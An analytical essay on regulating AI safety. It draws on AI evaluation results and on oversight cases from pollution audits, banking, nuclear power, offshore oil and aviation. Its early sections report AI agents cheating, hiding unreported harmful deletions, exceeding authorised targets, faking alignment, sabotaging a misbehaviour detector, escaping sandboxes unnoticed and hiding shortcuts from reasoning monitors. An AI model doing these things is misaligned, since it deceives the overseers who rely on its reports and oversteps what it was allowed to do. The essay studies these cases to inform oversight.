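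Gray Swan found that AI models differ widely in how often they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says the company used 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an AI agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

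A regulator could easily tell the best of these models from the worst, but would find it harder to apply an exact legal limit. Gray Swan's margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the law allowed 5%, the model would pass on its measured score, but its true rate might well be above the limit.

The score also depends on the tasks. CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, leaves a file containing the answer where the model can find it. Claude Opus 5.5 was again among the most honest models, with an 11% chance of cheating compared with 39% for the next best model, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of game tasks and in all tasks that involved writing reports or answering knowledge questions.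 CheatBench didn't tell the models to leave the file alone, so a lab could reasonably dispute whether using it was cheating. Whoever chose the tasks for a legal test would largely decide which models passed.

Somebody also has to decide which runs count as cheating. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds, because that model probably missed some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each case of cheating it found in older tests, and still warned that there could be others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this problem by planting loopholes in a task so that software can detect when a model uses one. Independent checkers would then reach the same verdict, at least about the planted loopholes.

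Clearer instructions help too. In AISI's simulated security tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an outsider it was not allowed to target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when AISI told the model that anything not listed was off limits. But vague wording was only part of the problem, because the model had often recognised the limits in its written reasoning and exceeded them anyway. This result fits quite well with Carlsmith's guess that a dangerous AI will be disobeying its instructions.

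### Underlying aims

A low cheating rate is good evidence about how a model behaves on tasks like those in the test. For existential safety, a regulator would want to know what the model would do if it had a real chance to take control, which depends on why it behaves well. It might share its makers' aims, or it might behave well only where misbehaviour would be noticed or where training has corrected it.

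An experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025 shows that a model's good behaviour can be misleading. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected. Without being trained to, it also began to consider harmful goals and to pretend that it shared its makers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training with human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not when programming, so an inspector who tested it only in conversation would have passed it.

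The same experiment shows how a prescriptive rule could backfire. The researchers gave the model different instructions during training, and strict warnings against cheating produced far more sabotage and deception than telling it that cheating was allowed. They theorize that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to connect cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing. A rule requiring labs to forbid cheating during training, which a legislator might sensibly have written, would have made the model in this experiment more dangerous.

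Tests of a model's aims become less informative when the model can tell it is being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports the results of a November 2026 OpenAI study that counted how often six models wrote that they suspected a test. In one test, the models voiced this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of runs, depending on the model. In real use of OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 4.6% to 23.5%. The models were far from perfect at telling tests from real use, but they did much better than chance.

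A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, and if it does, it doesn't always behave better. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says OpenAI found that the models most inclined to reason about how they were being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Zvi, writing about Gemini 4 Argon, also saw evidence in both directions. A regulator can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from a test score, because nobody knows how large the effect is or even whether it raises or lowers the score.

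### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is one of the best ways to find out why a model did something. People can read it themselves or have another AI model monitor it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such methods might stop working. AISI followed this in December with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

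*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem AI models could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. A model that can reason this much without writing it down can also do more planning that observers can't see, though the test did not show any model doing so.

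AISI also told models to try to escape from a simulated "sandbox", an enclosed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

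In the same tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test before its release.

Results about monitoring also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, an OpenAI-led study tested how well 13 models could control their written reasoning by giving them instructions about what it should look like. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that the models succeeded in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, which was reassuring for anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning. OpenAI later ran the same kind of test on GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of moderate length. A law passed that spring and based on the first result would have relied on a false assumption before the end of the year.

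A monitor can miss more violations when it has more to read. In a simulation that Exame describes, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse with the reasoning. The monitor may have accepted plausible explanations for bad actions, as people sometimes do.

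### A penalty that hid what it was meant to reduce

Training can accidentally put pressure on this kind of evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts on its tasks, but in one training run it also applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model therefore lost reward for discussing a shortcut, whether or not anyone would have noticed the shortcut itself.

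Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone monitoring its reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Written discussion of shortcuts had been a decent proxy for taking them, but it became a much worse one once the training penalised it. This is an example of Goodhart's law within a single training run, and neither the developers nor the model had to intend it.

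The accident happened to one company's model, so the figures may not carry over to others, but the mechanism probably does. Suppose a law made labs report how often their models wrote about cheating, and fined those with high rates. The easiest way to avoid the fine would be to train the models not to write about it, so the law would remove the evidence the regulator relied on. The indifferent lab in the economic example responded to incentives in a similar way when it moved all its effort into the part of safety that earned a reward.

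Google gives the accident as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. According to the safety report that Zvi quotes, the company avoids "training directly against our monitors" and urges the rest of the industry to keep reasoning readable. A regulator could turn this into a rule, which would be unusually easy to specify because an inspector can check what a lab rewards and penalises without knowing the model's aims. The rule would also have to require labs to look for accidents. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem* reports that when Anthropic reviewed the training tasks for one of its models in 2026, it found problems in more than 10% of them, including opportunities to cheat.

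### How many trials would be enough

Even a perfect test has to be very large to show that a failure is very rare. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ for small *p*. This drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A regulator who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

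If one of AISI's five models had never cheated in its 475 runs, AISI could have concluded only that it cheated less than about 0.6% of the time. A clean result in 54,000 coding tasks would put the rate below about one in 18,000. To show that a model fails less than once in a million cases, a lab would need about three million trials without a failure. Even that limit may not be strict enough, because AI agents that carried out ten million tasks a day at that failure rate would fail about ten times daily.

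A lab can run three million trials if each one is a short question that a computer can mark. This is much harder if each trial takes an agent a full day, since the test would keep 100,000 agents busy for a month. Somebody would also have to judge the results, and if the judge misses 51% of failures, as the monitor did in AISI's simulation, the lab needs about six million trials to reach the same conclusion.

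Test-awareness could greatly increase the number of trials needed. In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so only the trials in which it suspects nothing are informative. If it suspected a test 96% of the time, the regulator would have to run 75 million trials to get the three million informative ones.

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble the cases the model will handle in use. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, as in Byrnes's example of a car that had only been driven on a warm indoor track. OpenAI says it wants to know how models will behave in "far more situations than we can ever test". Running more trials of the same kind does not help, and none of them can safely include a real opportunity to take control, which is the situation Carlsmith worries about most.

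### Rules for tests that can only fail a model

Tests can catch dangerous models even if they can't prove that a model is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new model in five is dangerous, and that a set of tests catches 80% of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. Of every 100 models, 20 are dangerous and 16 of those fail. Four of the 84 that pass are dangerous, so the chance that a passing model is dangerous is a little under 5%, compared with 20% for an untested one. That is still too high to call the model safe, but a regulator who rejected the tests as imperfect would leave the risk about four times as high.

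Most of this benefit depends on what happens to the 16 models that fail. If the labs retrain them until they pass, and the retraining only hides the problem, all 20 dangerous models end up in use and the tests have achieved nothing. A rule that requires only a passing score allows this. A better rule would bar a lab from using a failed model until the lab had found the cause, and would require new tests that played no part in the retraining. Labs sometimes act on bad results without such a rule, as OpenAI did when it shelved a model in September 2026, but they can also decide not to.

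Regulators would need their own secret tests and would have to change them often. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in anyone's training data. Regulators would also need to set the terms of their access. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning of the system it was testing, and that AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A regulator with legal powers could have refused that condition.

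The law should also be careful about how it rewards a lab for passing. If passing protected the lab from lawsuits or further inspection, the lab would gain most from a model that did well on the tests and would have little reason to look for problems the tests had missed. A failed test can be grounds for stopping a model, and an ability that nobody can rule out can be grounds for stricter security. Neither rule needs a definition of existential safety, but both, like a safety case, would have to apply before a lab used the model internally.

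## Studies from other dangerous industries

Any rule about tests depends on people to run the tests honestly, report the results and act on them. Other dangerous industries have relied on people to do this for decades, and economists have measured how well some of their arrangements worked. AI differs from these industries in important ways, but people who run and inspect factories, banks and aircraft companies face many of the same temptations as people at an AI lab.

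### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

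Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system at 473 factories, working with the state's pollution regulator. They picked about half of the factories at random and changed four things there over two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
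- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in their smoke. When the independent engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, presumably because these attracted the least attention. The table shows the share of readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

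| System | Auditors' readings | Repeated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

The reform did not end false reporting, but across all pollutants it made auditors about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was over. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut theirs the most. They had good reason to, because the regulator was now more likely to learn how much they polluted and had a record of punishing violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the electricity or water of about one factory in ten.

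The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most. But some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported higher pollution at the factories under the reformed system. So the reform worked by changing what auditors gained from honesty, and it didn't require finding more honest auditors. This counts against the view that rules achieve little unless the people who apply them care about their purpose.

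AI labs usually choose their outside evaluators and negotiate the terms of access, as OpenAI did when it temporarily restricted which models AISI could use. The Gujarat results suggest that a government should assign the evaluators and pay them from a fund that all the labs contribute to. The repeated readings would be harder to copy. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters for the day, and the repeated readings guarded against this because they were taken on surprise visits. Surprise is much less useful with a model that can tell a test from real work, so the reform would improve tests of dangerous abilities more than tests of a model's aims.

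### Where inspectors look

The same researchers ran a second trial in Gujarat to find out whether more visits from government inspectors would help. A summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, describes a sample of 960 factories. The regulator gave 481 of them extra inspections, which it had to assign at random, and inspected the other 479 as before. The number of visits more than doubled, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) reported in their paper of the same name that compliance barely improved.

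According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, most factories had installed the filters and other devices that the regulator required, and these worked well when factories ran them. However, the regulator punished only the very worst polluters. Its inspectors already knew roughly who these were and visited them often. The extra random visits found many more factories slightly over the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit. The researchers compare this to police who impound the car of one speeding driver in a hundred, so that only someone driving at 100 miles an hour has much reason to worry.

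When inspectors could choose which factories to visit, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues modeled these decisions and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a simulation based on the trial, so it is less certain than the trial's results. The inspectors also had poor information, since they judged a whole year's pollution from a few visits of about half an hour each.

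This is good evidence for letting inspectors decide where to look, but much weaker evidence for letting them decide what counts as safe, because the pollution limits were fixed numbers that the inspectors couldn't change. An AI regulator would have only a few labs to visit, so its inspectors would instead choose which models, internal uses or incidents to examine within each lab. The idle filters also show why a law that makes a lab install software to monitor its AI agents should make somebody check that the software is running.

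### Banks that estimated their own risk

Gujarat's regulator set the limit and tried to measure the result. Bank regulators have delegated more by letting the largest banks estimate the risk of their own business, much as an AI lab would in a safety case.

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners absorb the first losses. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Under the older rules, an ordinary business loan needed the same share of capital whether the borrower was sound or shaky. In 2007 Germany adopted Basel II, an international agreement that allowed banks to use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. Riskier loans then needed more capital. Each model needed approval from supervisors, at least three years of prior use by the bank, and an annual recheck. A large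 bank could have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks, 45 of which adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the models in stages, so for a few years a company might have loans from two banks that were estimating the same probability, when only one bank's estimate determined that bank's capital requirement. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital.

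The banks seem to have known that these loans were riskier than they estimated. They charged these borrowers interest rates similar to or higher than those on the other loans, which would make little sense if they believed their own estimates. They also underestimated the risk most when they had the most to gain, for example when a bank was short of capital. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

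Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of outright fraud, and banks did not lower their old estimates when the new rules began to apply to them. The errors were worse for loans made after the reform, a pattern Behn and colleagues compare to Goodhart's law. They were also worse under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the risk themselves. The large banks that could afford the new system increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that stayed with the old one.

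These results are worrying for anyone who wants labs to assess their own risks. The German supervisors knew exactly what they wanted banks to estimate, had years of data and approved each model in advance, yet the estimates were still too low. Researchers could discover this only because they could count how many companies defaulted. Nobody could use a count like that to check a lab's estimate of the chance of losing control of its AI.

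The interest rates suggest that a regulator could also look for decisions in which the lab would lose money by fooling itself. Suppose a lab tells the government that a model can safely work without supervision, but won't give the model access to the lab's own payroll. The refusal is probably better evidence of what the lab believes than the claim is. This check helps when a lab is hiding what it thinks, but not when the lab is mistaken.

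Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler rules that give banks less discretion may work better. A flat capital requirement is wasteful because it treats safe and risky loans alike, but a bank can't lower it by adjusting its risk model. A cap on computing power has much the same strength and weakness.

### A safety code without penalties

Chemical companies tried to regulate themselves. Several events, the worst of them the Bhopal disaster, had damaged the industry's reputation, and the share of Americans who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet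 glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical companies, using official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each facility with others of similar size that made similar products. Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began. Afterwards, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly.

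The slower improvement was not statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies, so King and Lenox are more confident that the programme failed to reduce pollution than that it did harm. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half during the decade, so a member could truthfully report great progress even if the code had contributed nothing.

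Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed the industry until 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

The programme does seem to have prevented accidents, with estimates ranging from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. A likely reason it worked better on accidents than on pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary code can help firms do what is already in their interest, but does little about the harm they cause others. Voluntary AI programmes would then be better at preventing failures that embarrass a lab than existential ones.

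Drawing on this research, King later argued that effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of government regulation or pressure from outside groups, and often have third parties check compliance, according to Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Responsible Care has moved in that direction. The same trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits. The Gujarat findings are a reason to ask who chooses the auditors.

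### Nuclear power and the judgement of other operators

The American nuclear industry created a more successful scheme for regulating itself. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. The operators there had recognised the problem in time, but nobody made sure other plants learned from it.

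A presidential commission blamed attitudes as much as equipment. It thought the industry and its regulator had come to equate following the rules with being safe, and warned that such a mass of complicated rules could itself make plants less safe. People now make a similar argument about AI, and reach a similar conclusion. The commission concluded that the companies had to care about safety for its own sake, and it also wanted a stronger regulator.

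Later that year the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its teams include staff from other plants and spend about two weeks watching people work. They can judge things that no rule defines well, such as whether operators question an odd reading and whether managers want to hear bad news. INPO grades each plant, presents the grades to the industry's chief executives in private, and circulates reports of near misses. The industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

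A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. It is hard to say how much of this decline INPO caused, because every nuclear power company joined and the government tightened its rules in the same period.

King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely, considered it highly successful. They note that it might have worked better than Responsible Care because it had fewer members and because regulation of electricity limited the competition between them. It also had the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

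At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, experienced colleagues from the industry could recognise a bad culture, but it took the government to make the owner change it. INPO, the industry's own safety body, had criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company replaced its senior managers only after the shutdown.

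Even together, the two bodies missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had been worried about cracks at similar plants but had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks.

Like the nuclear companies, AI labs are few, and the public would probably blame them all for a disaster at one. An AI version of INPO could send engineers from one lab to find out whether another lab's staff feel able to stop a training run. But the power companies mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by helping one another, whereas engineers visiting a rival AI lab would see its most valuable secrets. INPO's teams also knew what good operation looked like, because some plants had run well for years.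 Nobody has yet run a superhuman AI system well, so the visitors could judge whether a lab was careful but not whether its care was enough.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

North Sea oil companies had detailed rules and a government inspector, and still suffered the deadliest offshore oil accident in history. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform switched on a pump without knowing the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas towards the fire, and 167 people died.

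The platform's written permit system should have stopped anyone from using the pump, but workers had got used to skipping parts of it. An inspector who visited a few weeks earlier hadn't noticed. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that such inspections were too superficial to show how well a company managed safety. The government department responsible for them also had the job of promoting oil production.

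Cullen recommended a different system in 1990. The government gave the job to a separate safety agency, and soon no company could operate a platform until the agency had accepted its safety case. In it, the company must identify whatever could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". The law does not specify what this requires for a particular platform. Engineers and inspectors usually ask whether a further precaution would cost far more than the extra safety is worth.

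A legislature can therefore require safety without specifying it, and this is the best precedent for doing the same with AI. British waters have not had another platform disaster on that scale in the decades since. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because such disasters were rare before 1988 too. Some of the improvement also came from an ordinary prescriptive rule. In 1989, before the new system existed, the government required companies to fit emergency valves that could shut off the pipelines to a burning platform.

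Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case. An independent review found that the people who prepared and checked the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for more than 30 years. As a result, they missed the danger that probably caused the fire. A lab that sincerely believed its model was safe could make the same mistake.

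Reviewers of offshore safety cases know how gas burns and how long steel lasts in a fire, so they can find errors in a company's calculations. This kind of checking will be harder for an AI lab's safety case, because an argument about what a model would do with a real chance to take control contains few such calculations.

### Boeing's own inspectors

Governments that lack expertise can borrow it from the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve new aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. They know the designs best, and the agency could never hire enough engineers to replace them. Boeing chose which of its employees did this work and paid their salaries.

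The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, relying on a single sensor at a time. Aviation rules don't allow one fault to cause a catastrophe, but Boeing rated a false activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would correct the problem within seconds. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the agency did not hear of it.

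Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training was necessary. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

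The rule against single faults was clear and quite good. It would have caught the design if the company had rated the danger correctly, so the failure had little to do with safety being hard to specify. As with the German banks, strict treatment depended on the company's own rating. A criterion that looks perfectly specifiable can still fail if the company decides when it applies.

In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who represented the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress changed the law in 2020 so that the FAA approves these employees individually, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. Who employs the evaluators also matters for proposals to put government evaluators inside AI labs. Evaluators can learn a great deal by sitting among a lab's engineers, but they may report less of it if they need the lab's approval for their next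 promotion than if the government pays them.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with hardly any accidents, and researchers have tried to find out how. *High reliability orgs and AI companies* summarises the field, which began with studies of a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. *Managing the Unexpected*, a well-known book on the subject, attributes their success to five habits:

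- They pay close attention to small failures and near misses.
- They distrust simple explanations.
- They watch what is happening at the moment more than they watch the plan.
- They prepare to recover from surprises.
- They let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever that person's rank.

NASA failed to practice the second habit before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. It had classed damage to the shuttle's heat shield as a familiar maintenance problem, which discouraged people from looking further.

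This is sensible advice, but three organisations are a small basis for a theory. The researchers chose them because they rarely failed. To know whether their habits caused this, researchers would also have to study organisations that did fail, some of which may well have had the same habits. The best attempt to apply the advice elsewhere was in hospitals. One report says that a programme based on it reduced serious safety events to zero over nine years. *High reliability orgs and AI companies* describes this result as hard to believe. The staff partly decided what counted as a serious safety event, so the figure could have improved without patients being any safer.

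The post also points out that people in these jobs do roughly the same thing every day and usually find out quickly when they make a mistake, while AI researchers keep building new things and may not find out for months. Arnold thought the design of new aircraft might be a closer comparison, since most new designs work, though the 737 MAX didn't.

### Whether careful cultures follow regulation

The cases mostly support the claim, made by a commenter on Arnold's post, that regulation makes companies careful. Research on reliability began with studies of three organisations, each of which was either part of a government or answered to a strict regulator. INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulatory programme, had no comparable backing, and its members polluted at least as much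 as non-members.

German banks also fit the commenter's prediction that regulation leads to highly developed risk management. Basel II made the largest banks build expensive departments and elaborate models for measuring risk, but their estimates were worse where the regulation applied.

Regulation also failed to create a careful culture in several industries that already had regulators. The nuclear industry had a strict regulator before Three Mile Island, and Piper Alpha had an inspector. The FAA oversaw Boeing for decades while the company's reputation for careful engineering declined. In both the nuclear and offshore industries, the culture improved only after an accident, so the accidents may explain some of the improvement credited to regulators, though probably not all of it. The chemical industry responded to the terrible accident at Bhopal with a code that nobody enforced, and it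 achieved much less on pollution.

A better version of the prediction is that firms become careful when a disaster has frightened them and someone with power keeps checking on them afterwards. These few industries can't prove it, since they are not a random sample. If it is right, it is bad news for existential safety, because the first condition requires a disaster that people survive.

### Learning without the accident

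AI labs do have smaller accidents. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 frightened many people, and a body like INPO could make sure every lab learned the details. Three Mile Island shows the value of such a body, because the warning from Davis-Besse existed but never reached the people who needed it.

Even a clear warning may not be enough when acting on it is expensive. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA could still ground the fleet then, but a regulator that delayed after a warning about loss of control of an AI system might not be able to intervene later.

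The size of the possible harm also changes what counts as a successful reform. In Gujarat, auditors under the old system wrongly passed about 29% of readings, and the reform reduced this to about 5%. This was an excellent result because each false reading let through a limited amount of pollution and the total fell. If ten frontier models each had one dangerous flaw, and evaluators missed each flaw independently at those rates, the chance of missing at least one would fall from about 97% to about 43%. Finding nearly all the flaws would be a great improvement for most kinds of harm, but a 43% chance of missing one would be far too high if a single missed flaw could end in extinction.

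## What AI labs have done under their own safety promises

If buy-in can replace regulation, labs should behave well when no law forces them to. Labs have made written safety promises since 2023, and outsiders have checked some of those promises.

### How a safety framework works

Labs make their most detailed promises in documents called safety frameworks. A framework names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the lab must have in place once a model has it. The lab may also promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months.

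In May 2025, Anthropic moved up a level under its own safety policy and introduced stricter safeguards for some of its models. These include software that checks both requests and answers for dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build these filters, and that it could do so at a reasonable cost.

OpenAI's framework led it to delay the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later, it released the model with extra safeguards.

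### Promises to the White House

Those accounts come from the companies themselves. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) provided an outside check. They examined eight commitments that 15 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and Apple made a year later. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had kept its promise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

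Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This is one of the easier parts of safety to specify and inspect. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights and kept quiet to avoid helping thieves, and some of the companies hardly develop models at all. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three available points, so the need for secrecy only partly excuses the low scores.

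Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, largely because companies that made neither received a full score. Every company reported what its models could do, but these reports also help advertise the models.

The commitments were so vague that two scorers working separately disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 answers. Companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for example, and Meta earned that point for working with child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting sexual exploitation there. Voluntary promises, like laws, are therefore hard to word precisely, and there is no court to decide what they mean.

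Wang and colleagues also could not tell what the companies would have done without the promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum's members may care more, or they may be larger companies that publish more documents.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what labs do. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies until early June 2026, and seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas. The table shows the four companies that both projects assessed.

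| Company | White House commitments shown to be met by the end of 2024 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | D+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | D+ |
| Google | 77% | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | F |

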